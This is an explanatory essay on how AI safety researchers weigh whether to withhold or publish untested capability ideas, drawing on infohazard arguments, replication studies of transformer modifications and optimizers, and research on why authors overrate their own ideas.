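# How AI safety researchers judge whether their own capability ideas are dangerous

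## What a capability idea is and the choice its author faces

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including a loss of human control over them. Safety researchers study the same neural networks as the engineers who make those networks more powerful, often with the same tools. Occasionally, a safety researcher thinks of a way to make AI systems better or cheaper without trying to. Some of these researchers fear that telling anyone would speed up a technology they consider dangerous. Usually nobody has tried the idea, so nobody knows whether sharing it would have that effect.

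Suppose a researcher works in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find out which computations a trained network carries out and how. She is studying a small language model and notices that some of its early layers do nearly the same simple thing whatever text she feeds them. She thinks an operation that needs less computation could replace those layers, and that a large model with this substitution might cost much less to train. She has half a page of notes and has run no experiments. She can keep the notes to herself, send them to a few people she trusts, post them on a forum or write a paper. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023), who describe a similar range of audiences for interpretability research, point out that an idea can't be moved back to a smaller audience, because once it is on the internet, someone will have saved a copy or will remember the method and rebuild it.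 She can always share the idea more widely later, but until she shares it with someone, she can't find out from others whether it is old or wrong.

Something close to this has happened. In December 2022 a group of researchers published H3, a design for language models that can handle longer texts. The usual design, the transformer, uses a mechanism called attention, which compares every piece of a text with every other piece, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation. H3 uses a different component, for which doubling the length only slightly more than doubles the computation. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* recounts that the designers credited an interpretability study by the AI company Anthropic as an inspiration. The study was about "induction heads", parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.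 A second design, Hyena, built on H3 and drew on the same study.

One commenter on the case study replied that, as far as he knew, no advance like H3 had contributed to the best models, and that such gains tend not to last as models grow. The Stanford researcher Christopher Potts sees H3 more favorably. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he lists it among many cases where studying a network led to a better one, starting with a record-setting image classifier from 2013. Both can be right, since a design can beat its rivals in a paper and never be used in a leading product. The commenter also said, in favor of caution, that because so few advances last, little can be learned from the harmless cases so far, and that a single advance that did last could have a very large effect.

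### The terms

A *capability idea* is a proposal that would, if it worked, make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train or run. The researcher's substitution is a capability idea whether or not it works. Conjecture, an AI safety company that published its internal secrecy policy in 2022, assumed that some of its staff would come across such ideas while working on *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. Its examples of what to protect include code that trains networks faster, a new technique for doing so, and a specific theory that leads to such a technique.

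In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an *infohazard* as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. One of his examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The information need not be detailed. Bostrom thinks the bare idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. A capability idea is usually of this sort, a sentence or two that leaves the engineering to others.

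Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so if the cheaper layers would ruin the model, the claim that they make training cheaper is not an infohazard, however alarming it sounded at first. Someone might still try the idea, fail, and find something better along the way, but any undeveloped suggestion carries that risk. The researcher with her half page of notes does not know whether she has an infohazard, only that she would have one if the idea worked.

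*Exfohazard* is a narrower word than Bostrom's "infohazard". It means information that is harmless to its holder but dangerous if widely known. The forum post *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* called for a separate term for such information, because people had begun to use "infohazard" for information that hurts the person who hears it, such as a spoiler. Its example is a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. One person who knew the recipe would lose nothing and might even profit, but society would much rather that nobody knew it than that everybody did. In AI safety, the usual example is a capability idea that works. An exfohazard is still an infohazard by Bostrom's definition, but the newer word specifies that the holder is safe. Self-interest therefore gives her no reason to keep quiet. If anything, it gives her a reason to share the idea,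 since a good idea can make a career.

*Withholding* means keeping an idea to oneself or to a small trusted group. The larger the group, the more likely the idea is to leak. Conjecture calculated that if thirty people share a secret and each is 95 percent likely to keep it, the chance that all thirty do is 21 percent. If each is 99 percent likely to keep it, the chance is still only 74 percent.

### The case for silence

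Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, put the argument for withholding capability ideas in its most general form in a May 2024 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The argument is hard to dismiss because it does not depend on anyone having had a brilliant idea.

Leake argues that far more people are trying to build very powerful AI than are trying to make it safe, that they have far more money and hardware, and that making such a system safe is much harder than building it. Once an insight into how AI works is public, both groups can use it, but the larger, richer group with the easier job will get more out of it, whatever the researcher who published it intended. Leake also thinks that any design for a safe AI is only a few changes away from a design for an unsafe one, so research that helps only alignment is very rare. Because the outcome depends on which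 group finishes first, Leake wants researchers to ask not just whether a piece of work helps alignment, but whether it helps alignment *more* than it helps capabilities. Leake thinks the answer is almost always no.

Leake then answers some natural excuses. One is that the idea is too small to matter. Leake replies that the overall chance of catastrophe depends on many small pushes, and that a small push in the wrong direction is still in the wrong direction. Another is that the idea is already public. Leake replies that being public is a matter of degree, and that if a ship has 85 percent sailed, there is no reason to help it to 87. Bostrom independently supports this point with his description of an "attention hazard", where merely pointing at known information raises the risk because an adversary with countless options gains a lot from learning which ones deserve a look. Conjecture went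 further and treated even its interest in a published technique for faster training as sensitive. Leake also argues that attaching a warning to an idea tells people where to look. The post therefore advises sharing ideas only with trusted alignment researchers, which in practice meant keeping them to oneself, since no good infrastructure for such sharing existed.

The weakest step in the argument is the move from "more people could use it" to "it helps them more". One commenter on the same forum thread assumed that capability researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and that the two groups are equally skilled. Then even if every safety researcher switched to capability work full time, capabilities would advance less than 10 percent faster. The commenter also assumed that safety research would slow by half if safety researchers all stopped publishing. On these assumptions,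 a stray insight from safety researchers would speed up capabilities very little, while silence would slow safety research a lot. Defenders of Leake's position can answer that some safety work has had a far larger effect than the number of people behind it would suggest. Their favourite example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that people developed partly for safety and that helped turn raw text predictors into popular products. Other researchers dispute how much that method sped up capabilities.

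Leake's counting is also lopsided. If small harms from publishing add up, so do small losses from not publishing, such as a correction that never comes or a month that a colleague spends on a dead end someone else had already explored. Both should be counted, and once they are, their sizes matter after all.

A more pressing difficulty for the researcher with her notes is that Leake's argument concerns insights, and she may not have one. An idea that fails helps neither group, so keeping it secret deprives her of feedback and protects nobody. Leo Gao and Lawrence Chan made a related point in reply to Leake, arguing that ideas which help capabilities a lot are very hard to find. Caution is still reasonable, because a few research findings account for most of the impact, as Hobbhahn and Chan observe, citing the paper that introduced the transformer. Someone who has published five minor results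 without harm has therefore learned very little about what a major one would do. Hobbhahn and Chan also suspect that interpretability has produced few capability gains so far partly because it is not yet very good, in which case its past record would be a poor guide to what happens when it improves. The case for silence is strong for a rare kind of idea, but it is hard to tell whether one has that kind.

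### Four questions

It helps to break the word "dangerous" into parts. To know whether sharing a capability idea would be dangerous, its author has to answer four questions:

1. Does the idea work at scale, in large models and not only on paper or in a toy?
2. Is it new to the people who could use it?
3. How much would it change?
4. Would sharing it make anyone act?

The division is only a way to order the arguments, which discussions of the subject tend to run together; it is not an established scheme. The closest published equivalent is by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren, 2023) argues that people should call an idea infohazardous only when they have strong empirical evidence that it advances capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that it works on real systems at scale,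 and that the field does not already know it. Millidge also requires that the idea have no bearing on safety. That is reasonable to consider before deciding, but it belongs with the benefits of sharing, whereas the question of whether anyone would act on the idea belongs with the harm. He asks for strong evidence because he is setting a bar for public claims, and a researcher deciding privately what to do with an idea has to rely on less.

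The answer to any one of these questions can be enough to show that an idea is not dangerous. If the cheaper layers make the model much worse, publishing them gives nobody a useful method. If three companies adopted them last year, publication does little beyond drawing some attention to them. If they cut training costs by half a percent, publication changes very little. If nobody who trains large models reads the post or believes it, publication has no effect. Calling an idea dangerous is therefore a claim about all four questions at once, and it is no more likely to be true than the least likely of its parts.

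An idea that doesn't work at scale today may work later, because it may be one component of a method whose other components do not exist yet. Better heat-resistant tiles, for example, would have been of little use before there were rockets. Whether anyone would act on an idea also depends on who presents it and how, as much as on the idea itself. People will start working on a method if a famous researcher presents it at a large conference with code that runs, but they probably won't if an unknown researcher suggests it in a forum comment.

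The assumption that nobody has time to follow up an obscure suggestion is less safe than it was. Willison (2026) quotes a September 2026 remark by the mathematician Terence Tao that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it first. Tao was talking about mathematics, where a machine can often check a proposed answer cheaply. Testing whether a new training method still works in a large model takes a lot of expensive hardware, so his observation may apply only in part to capability ideas.

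The researcher has not run the experiment, so she has no direct evidence that her idea works, and without some sign of an effect she cannot estimate its size. Whether the idea is new depends on the *frontier*, the most advanced models and methods in existence. Companies keep many of these unpublished, so she can't fully confirm that the idea is new by searching the open literature, though she may find that it is old. To guess whether anyone would act on it, she would need to know what the people who train large models are already trying and what they have given up on. A clever argument for why the idea *should* work helps indirectly with the question of whether it does, but on the other three questions she is mostly relying on her own excitement.

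The post *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* warns that one person's analysis, however careful, is not evidence that publication is safe. That seems right, and it applies equally to one person's conclusion that publication is dangerous. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that a committee that includes outside reviewers, rather than the author, decide whether to withhold the work. The author would fill in a written template that states the threat, how plausible it is and how large the harm would be. A researcher without such a committee still has to decide whom to ask, and asking even one person means telling them about the idea.

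## How often new machine-learning ideas work

The researcher with her half page of notes can judge her idea by how convincing it sounds, or she can start from the share of other people's ideas that worked. That share is the *base rate*, and it gives her an estimate before she looks at the details of her own idea. Nobody keeps a register of all ideas about neural networks, and most were probably never published. But several groups have taken changes that other researchers published as improvements and retested them under equal conditions. Since early 2026, some engineers have also let AI agents try hundreds of new changes and counted the ones worth keeping.

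### Published improvements, tested again

By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of modifications to the transformer, usually with experiments that showed a gain, yet the most widely used models contained few of them. To find out why, Fedus, Narang and colleagues rewrote more than forty modifications in one shared codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They compared each with the same plain transformer, which had 223 million *parameters*, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. They kept the training settings the same in nearly every case and tried to match either the number of parameters or the amount of computation. They scored every version on predicting unseen text, answering questions, summarizing articles and translating English into German.

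Most of the modifications gave no meaningful gain, and some made performance noticeably worse. A later group counted about five that clearly helped. Most of the helpful ones either were small changes, such as a different formula for one step inside each layer, or made the model bigger or slower. A few were more ambitious, but their inventors had developed them in the same codebase that Fedus and colleagues used for the comparison. This suggests some gains depend on the surrounding code and disappear when someone rebuilds the idea elsewhere.

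To check that they had copied the modifications correctly, Fedus and colleagues wrote to the inventors of twelve techniques. Six answered, and all six confirmed that the new versions were correct. To check whether the fixed settings favored the plain transformer, the team tried 25 configurations of one modification, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat their first attempt, and the best still did worse than the plain model. They ran this check on only one of more than forty modifications, so the fixed settings may still have put others at a disadvantage.

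Something similar had happened with *optimizers*, the rules that decide how to adjust each parameter after every batch of training examples. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020) found more than a hundred of them in the literature and noted that most had been tested only in the paper that introduced them. They tested fifteen popular ones on eight problems with varying amounts of tuning, using 53,760 training runs. The ranking changed from problem to problem. None of the newer methods consistently beat Adam, which dates from 2014, and they advised the field that "there are now enough optimizers".

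The models in both studies were tiny by current standards. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications in a model of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained every version on the same text and scored it on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. To measure how much the score varies by chance, they also trained the unmodified model three times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. It averaged 48.3 percent, and its score typically varied by about 0.2 points between runs.

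Six of the 19 modifications scored better than luck would easily explain, six scored worse, and seven made no detectable difference. If none of the changes had any effect and each had a 5 percent chance of looking good by accident, there would be a 62 percent chance of at least one false winner. Zhao and colleagues therefore required stronger evidence for each change, in proportion to the number of changes they had tried, and only two of the six winners passed. One of them, HybridNorm, rearranges the steps that keep the numbers inside a network from growing too large. In a model with 3 billion parameters, training with HybridNorm broke down in all three attempts. That left one change, Softpick, which makes the model ignore words that get little attention and raised the average score by 0.9 points.

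One in 19 is the lowest estimate of the success rate, and results from the larger model suggest a higher one. The team tested seven promising changes again at 3 billion parameters, including two whose earlier gains were small enough that they could have been luck. All seven beat the unmodified model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The unmodified model was trained only once for this comparison, so an unusually bad run would make all seven changes look better than they are. Still, the smallest gain is more than four times the usual run-to-run variation in the smaller model, so luck probably does not explain all of it. The ranking of the seven changes also differed a great deal between the two models, and the best change in the larger model had ranked seventh in the smaller one.

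Inventors of new optimizers had commonly claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the optimizer most developers used. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten newer optimizers separately on language models and found no speedup above 1.4 times. At 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size they tried, the best optimizers were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and the resulting models did no better on tests of ability.

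Much of the missing speedup had appeared in the original results because the inventors compared their optimizers with a badly tuned AdamW. Several papers had copied their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Changing one of those settings, the size of the optimizer's steps, made AdamW up to twice as fast in a small model. The inventors of an optimizer called Sophia had tuned that setting for AdamW, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which misled them about the best value. With properly shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia in models below half a billion parameters.

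*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) argues that many published methods for training models to reason mostly teach them what the test looks like. When the researchers also gave the original models some practice with the test, the performance gap between them and the specially trained versions shrank substantially.

Some new ideas do work. Muon, an optimizer that adjusts whole blocks of parameters together, was among the fastest that Wen and colleagues tested, and the Chinese lab Moonshot used a variant of it to train its large model Kimi K2. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that a modified Muon trained models of 1.2 billion parameters 20 to 30 percent faster than AdamW, and that its lead grew with longer training. The modified Muon was still ahead at 8 billion parameters, although Wen and colleagues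 had predicted from their smaller runs that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion.

How well the Muon optimizer works depends on how it is implemented. In the experiments of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW every time the two trained on the same amount of data. But on language models, AdamW did better for the same training time, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of its running time. According to Wen and colleagues, a better implementation can cut that kind of overhead to under 10 percent. This is one form of the *theory-practice gap*, the work and further insight that an idea needs before it does anything useful. A researcher who had thought of Muon's principle would still have needed to work out an efficient implementation.

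### Untested changes in automated loops

A published improvement has already passed its inventor's test, though that test may have been flawed. The closest thing to a count of how many untested ideas work comes from automated experiment loops, in which an AI agent changes a training program, runs the training, and keeps the change if the score improves.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, let an AI agent work on the training of a small language model for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, or about 3 percent (Kahn 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*). Together the 20 changes made a larger but still fairly small model train 11 percent faster, or roughly half a percent each. Tobias Lütke, head of the online-shopping company Shopify, ran the same kind of agent overnight on a model for his company's data and reported a 19 percent gain after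 37 experiments. His starting model probably had a lot of room for improvement, since so few attempts produced such a large gain.

Engineers at Meta ran a larger series of automated experiments on a commercial model that ranks search suggestions. Li, Liang and Raj (2026) report in *MLE Agents* that over 31 days their agent completed 1,097 experiments and kept 325 changes, or about 30 percent. Earlier, simpler runs kept 10 of 64 changes on the same model and 5 of 43 on a related one.

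The 30 percent figure probably greatly overstates how often the changes helped. Li and colleagues kept a change if it beat an unchanged copy of the model by a fixed margin, the average difference between repeated runs. If that means the average size of the difference, and the differences follow a bell curve, a useless change would clear the margin about one time in five. Many of the 325 accepted changes may therefore be noise. Li and colleagues also caution that the acceptances are only decisions made during a search, and that some of the changes they kept turned out to make the model worse.

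The combined effect of the retained changes was also modest, a 3.4 percent improvement in the team's error measure. When Meta tested the new model on real users, they searched 0.23 percent more, plus or minus 0.15 points, and the page took longer to appear. The agent found its best model well before the end, and none of its later experiments improved on it.

Most of these changes are also not "ideas" in the sense that worries a safety researcher. The two biggest contributions at Meta came mainly from weakening and then removing one existing setting. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that its agents combined and transferred known techniques and proposed nothing as structurally new as the original transformer. An agent that tries small variations on a working program should succeed more often than a person who proposes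 to replace part of it, but gain less from each success.

| Who tested | What they tried | What held up | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedus and colleagues | More than 40 published transformer modifications | About 5 | Mostly small, or at the price of a bigger or slower model |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 15 popular optimizers | No newer one consistently beat Adam | None that was consistent |
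| Wen and colleagues | 10 optimizers against AdamW | Several, including Muon | At most 1.4 times as fast, about 1.1 times in the largest model |
| Zhao and colleagues | 19 newer transformer modifications | 1 by a strict standard, 7 by a loose one | 0.9 to 1.7 points on tests in the larger model |
| Karpathy, in Kahn | 700 changes by an AI agent | 20 | 11 percent faster training in total |
| Li and colleagues | 1,097 changes by an AI agent | 325, many perhaps by luck | 0.23 percent more searches in total |

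### From these counts to an untested idea

None of these rates applies directly to the researcher's plan to replace some early layers with an operation that needs less compute, and most of the corrections lower her chances. Someone had already built each of the transformer modifications and optimizers, found a gain and written it up, while many similar ideas must have failed without leading to a paper. Zhao and colleagues also required at least one published result in a model of half a billion parameters or more. If most ideas that got that far failed a fair test, an idea that has never left a notebook should be less likely to work.

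Published comparisons may understate how often new ideas work. Fedus and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each modification, so changes that need different settings looked worse than they were. Some changes may help only in models far larger than any these groups could afford to train. One of the worst performers in the 2026 comparison came from Moonshot's researchers, who had reported benefits in a much larger model of a different type. Zhao and colleagues tested only one variant of it, and they limit their conclusion to models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

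Ideas can also become less effective as models grow. The speedups that Wen and colleagues measured shrank in larger models, and HybridNorm, one of two clear winners in small models, eventually failed to train at all. Most of the gains that Zhao and colleagues carried over to the larger model did survive, so small-model results are useful, but they are a poor guide to how much an idea will matter in a model hundreds of times larger. Companies that run such comparisons on their biggest models seldom publish the failures.

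The standard for success matters more than any of this. In these counts, a change "worked" if it beat a baseline by more than noise, and some of the kept changes didn't do even that. Making training half a percent faster is routine at an AI company and would worry nobody. Based on these figures, a fair starting guess seems to be that an untested idea from someone outside the large labs has a few percent chance of helping large models at all, and a several times smaller chance of helping them a lot. Both estimates are rough because nobody has counted ideas of exactly this kind.

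### Knowing which ideas are correct

If so few ideas work, knowing which ones do is much more valuable than having the ideas. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, made this point in 2024 in reply to Tamsin Leake's case for silence. He argued that high-level ideas are generally not that valuable in themselves because there are too many of them, and that people who build AI learn to ignore an idea unless it comes with strong experimental evidence or the backing of a highly respected researcher.

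A rival who obtained the 20 good changes from Karpathy's loop would have the 11 percent speedup the same day, while one who obtained all 700 proposed changes, with no record of which ones worked, would have to rerun most of the experiments.

Lawrence Chan agreed with Gao, and said that several successful methods, including Adam, arguably worked for reasons other than those their inventors gave. He also said that many brilliant ideas came to nothing, including much of the work on Bayesian neural networks, which estimate their own uncertainty. If he is right, the quality of the reasoning behind an idea is a poor guide to whether it will work, so a good argument for an idea is a weak reason to be alarmed by it.

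AI systems also struggle to judge ideas before testing them. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) had an AI judge predict, before any training run, whether a proposed change to a training program would help. As successful changes accumulated, the accuracy of the judge's confident verdicts fell from 82.8 percent to 56.9 percent, but it kept giving them. When Ji and Ding gave the judge a record of similar past attempts and their outcomes, its accuracy in the later stage rose to 83.5 percent. This fits Gao's view, since knowledge of earlier results restored the judge's accuracy.

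Gao wrote before anyone could have an agent try 700 changes in two days. Such testing weakens his argument, because an outsider who hears an untested idea can now more easily find out whether it works, at least in a small model. But the agents also produce hundreds of ideas themselves, so one more suggestion adds little unless it is of a kind that they don't come up with.

### Why a few ideas matter so much

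AI methods are improving fast, so a low base rate of success for new ideas is not reassuring. For example, volunteers compete to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, this took 45 minutes in early 2024, 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. This nineteenfold speedup required no extra hardware and came from many cumulative changes, including the Muon optimizer.

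Two other changes on that list, QK-Norm and ReLU², are also among the 19 that Zhao and colleagues tested. Each raised the score by about half a point, missed the strict standard, and then helped again in the larger model. So a strict test can reject small gains that are real, and these add up, which gives some support to Leake's claim that many small pushes matter. But the record does not include how many proposals the volunteers tried and dropped, and a method that speeds up a tiny model by a third may do much less for a huge one.

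Some ideas have mattered far more than most. One of the forty-odd modifications that Fedus and colleagues tested was the mixture of experts, in which a model contains many alternative sub-networks and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. This lets the model have many more parameters without much more computation. A version with nearly three times as many parameters as the plain transformer predicted text better with about 5 percent more computation. Mixtures of experts have since become common among the largest language models, including DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Two smaller improvements from the same comparison, an activation formula called SwiGLU and a simpler way of keeping numbers in range, are now standard in models such as Llama and Mistral.

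Almost none of the forty transformer modifications in the 2021 results worked, but one, mixture of experts, changed how companies build their largest models. Someone who dismissed them all would have missed it, which is the best argument for caution in these numbers. But mixture of experts was already well developed. Researchers had published it, with experiments, years before, and Google engineers had put a great deal of work into making it run efficiently.

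### The safety field's own record

Chan also argued in 2024 that alignment work had in practice produced very few capability insights, if any. He thought this was unsurprising, since research usually makes more progress toward its own goal than toward a neighboring one. He added that most of the work behind a capability advance is running experiments to show that the insight is right, so someone who has a correct insight by accident has done only a small part of the work.

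The record is more mixed than that, as H3 and Christopher Potts's other cases show, and it leaves out whatever people chose to hide. The former head of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that releases open language models, has written that the group delayed or never released a number of its findings because it feared the consequences. Chan anticipated this problem and suggested that people who knew of examples too dangerous to name should at least say they had some, so that a trusted third party could check.

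He also anticipated the objection that a clean record proves little because a few insights matter much more than the rest. He answered that one would still need a plausible story of how alignment work would produce such an insight, since most insights in machine learning turn out to be useless or misleading. That is fair, but the record is too small to rule out a serious risk. If alignment researchers had produced a hundred promising capability ideas and none had changed the field, the true rate of field-changing ideas could still be as high as 3 percent.

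Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one of two cases that come up whenever people argue about this record. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Leake's defenders cite this method because it helped turn text predictors into popular products.

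An opponent in the same debate said that the method makes models worse at some things, and pointed out that a model without this training can play chess very well. These claims are partly about different things. A method can add little to a model's abilities and still make them much easier to use, which brings in customers and money for larger models. The method may have had a large effect this way, though nobody knows how soon a company with a commercial motive would have found it. Either way, it came out of years of deliberate research with published experiments, so it is weak evidence about the danger of an untested idea in someone's notes.

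Chain-of-thought prompting is a closer match. It means asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, which often improves the answers, sometimes by a lot. Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the paper on the technique came 19 months after the one that introduced GPT-3. For a year and a half, then, a publicly released model had been much more capable than people thought. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, said without giving a source that Conjecture knew of the technique and kept it secret for a month or two, during which several other people came up with it independently. The commenter thought the secrecy was pointless, since any schoolteacher could have said that the technique was a good idea.

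If the account is right, the safety field has had at least one capability idea that worked and mattered. That idea was unusually easy to test. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could have asked it to think step by step and compared the answers, whereas a new optimizer or a modified transformer needs code, hardware and many training runs before anyone can tell whether it helps.

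## Why authors overrate ideas they have not tested

An untested idea from outside the large labs probably has a few percent chance of helping large models. The researcher with her half page of notes may accept that figure for ideas in general and still feel fairly sure that her more efficient layers would work, because she can see why they should. No study seems to have asked safety researchers for odds on their own capability ideas and then tested the ideas, so nobody can say how much researchers overrate them. But people who have heard many such ideas describe this pattern, and research on inventors, on machine-learning experts and on learning from incomplete results helps explain it.

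### Misjudging what is new

Beren Millidge has doubts about secrecy partly because of the secret ideas people have shared with him. In his 2023 post, he recalls many occasions when people told him they had thought of something "super infohazardous" that might substantially advance capabilities. When they later explained the idea, he recognized a method that had been in the public literature for several years, with very mixed evidence that it worked. Few people used the method because it was unreliable, so the person who reinvented it had never heard of it.

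Millidge was arguing against strong secrecy norms, and he gives no count. He also heard only ideas that people eventually agreed to tell him, and someone with a truly valuable idea may have kept it from him. His account is good evidence that reinvention is common among ideas people end up sharing, but weaker evidence about the rest.

A literature search would catch many of these cases, but Millidge argues that authors skip it because searching properly is slow and dull. An author who means to develop an idea has to search anyway, but one who has already decided that the idea is too dangerous to pursue sees no reason to check whether it is old, even though a search would reveal almost nothing about the idea to anyone else.

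Even a thorough search covers only published work. Lawrence Chan said in the 2024 exchange with Leake that it is often hard to know where the frontier is, because it is so far ahead and so much of it is secret. A researcher who works outside the largest labs and doesn't follow the newest papers will naturally think her insights are newer than they are. The frontier is much closer in her own area of safety research, and her daily work keeps her near it. She can therefore be good at judging what is new in interpretability without noticing that she is bad at judging what is new in training methods.

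Failed attempts are harder still to find, because academics can rarely publish a paper that reports only a failure. Millidge concludes that many apparent gaps in the literature are places where PhD students tried the obvious thing, failed and moved on. An author who searches and finds nothing may therefore think an idea is new when others have already tried it without success.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that people have already tried a thousand simple ideas, of which 3 percent work, and that they publish nine in ten of the successes and one in twenty of the failures. The literature then contains 27 of the 30 working ideas and about 48 of the 970 failures. A search finds nothing on the remaining 925 or so, of which only 3 work. So if someone has already tried an idea, an empty search lowers its chance of success from 3 percent to about 0.3 percent.

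If nobody has tried the idea, the chance stays at 3 percent. It also stays at 3 percent if the only people who tried it work at companies that don't publish their results, but then the idea isn't new to the people best placed to use it.

Millidge thinks somebody has usually already tried a safety researcher's capability idea, because far more people work on capabilities than on safety, they share their results more freely, and their experiments give them quicker and clearer answers. He compares the field to an efficient market, where easy profits don't last. He allows that some gaps remain. Chain-of-thought prompting was a large gap for more than a year and a half after GPT-3 appeared.

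### Mistaking a plausible idea for a correct one

Chan lists batch normalization, along with Adam, among the methods that worked, arguably for reasons other than the ones people gave. Batch normalization rescales the numbers inside a network using the average and spread of each batch of training examples. Its inventors said it helped by keeping the inputs to each layer steady, but later experiments did little to support this explanation. Chan also lists the algorithm that became PPO, for years a standard way to train models on human feedback. He thinks some clever ideas even did harm in the long run, such as the many ways people found to build assumptions about a problem into a network's structure.

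He partly blames how people learn the field. Nobody teaches newcomers its history, so they don't see the clever ideas that failed, or how often researchers worked out the "insight" after they already had the result. This gives them the impression that insights caused more of the progress than they did. For example, an interpretability researcher who has read a hundred successful papers, each with a neat argument in its introduction, has seen success follow the argument every time.

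Experts also struggle to tell which ideas will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave 25 researchers who study language descriptions of 45 pairs of methods from published papers. The methods in each pair had the same goal, and the experts judged which had scored better. They worked in groups of five on topics they knew, and two thirds had published on their topic. They spent about nine minutes on each answer. The majority vote was right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than chance. Counting only the most accurate person on each topic, chosen afterwards, raised the figure to 60 percent.

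The experts agreed with the majority about three times in four, so they shared a sense of what a promising idea looks like, but it did not match the results. They often chose wrongly when the method with more mathematics was the worse one. The test was hard because both ideas in each pair had already made it into a paper, and two such ideas are harder to tell apart than a good idea and a hopeless one. With only 45 pairs, luck alone could also have moved the score by 15 points in either direction.

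Researchers may get better at judging untested ideas by learning how earlier ideas turned out. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, also did about as well as a coin at first. When Wen, Si and colleagues trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons between ideas, its accuracy on newer pairs rose from 52 to 77 percent. When they instead trained it on its own written arguments, keeping only those that had led to the right answer, its accuracy stayed around 48 percent. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) calls such outcomes "very hard to predict", but notes that researchers do form useful intuitions from patterns in earlier work.

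Newer AI models predict better, and their errors show how a forecaster can overrate ideas without being vain. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight old machine-learning contests, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. Half the changes were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Before seeing the results, five models predicted the new score after each change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 percent of the time, but its predictions explained only about half of the variation in the results.

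Bansal and colleagues say that all five models underestimated the changes, because a large real change usually went with a smaller predicted one. But an author starts with a prediction and wants to know the result, and in that direction the same data show that the models exaggerated. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of a given size, the real change was on average about four fifths as large (the share of variation it explained, 0.49, divided by the slope of the line fitted to its predictions, 0.61). For Kimi K3, the weakest of the five, the real change was about three fifths as large.

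Any forecaster tends to overrate the ideas that excite her if she knows only part of what matters and doesn't shrink her predictions enough to allow for what she doesn't know. Some of her ideas look better than they are and some look worse, and she is more likely to be excited by the ones that look better.

When few ideas work, most of the ideas a researcher finds convincing will fail, even if her judgment is good. Suppose she has 100 ideas, 3 of which would work, and she finds 80 percent of the working ideas convincing but only 20 percent of the others. That is much better than the experts did in the test of paired ideas. She will be convinced by two or three of the working ideas and about 19 of the 97 failures. So an idea she finds convincing has about an 11 percent chance of working, compared with 3 percent for an idea picked at random.

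### Preferring one's own ideas

People also judge a theory more favorably when they think of it as theirs. In *The SPOT Effect* (Gregg, Mahadevan and Sedikides, 2017), participants in three experiments read about a theory, saw evidence one piece at a time, and rated the theory after each piece. For some participants, the text repeatedly called the theory their own. These participants were more inclined to think it true, even though they had not invented it and the label was arbitrary.

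The bias was small, ranging from 0.23 to 0.34 standard deviations according to Improbable Research's *Introducing the SPOT effect* (2016). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average "owner" rated the theory higher than about 60 percent of the people who had no link to it. Jarrett, writing for the British Psychological Society, thought the practical implications were probably limited, while Gregg and colleagues stressed how little it took to produce the bias. A researcher who has worked on an idea for a month is tied to it by far more than a label, so her bias may be larger, but these experiments did not measure that.

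AI models don't seem to favor their own ideas, at least in machine learning. Bansal and colleagues checked whether models' predictions were more optimistic for changes they had proposed themselves than for changes proposed by other models, and found almost no difference.

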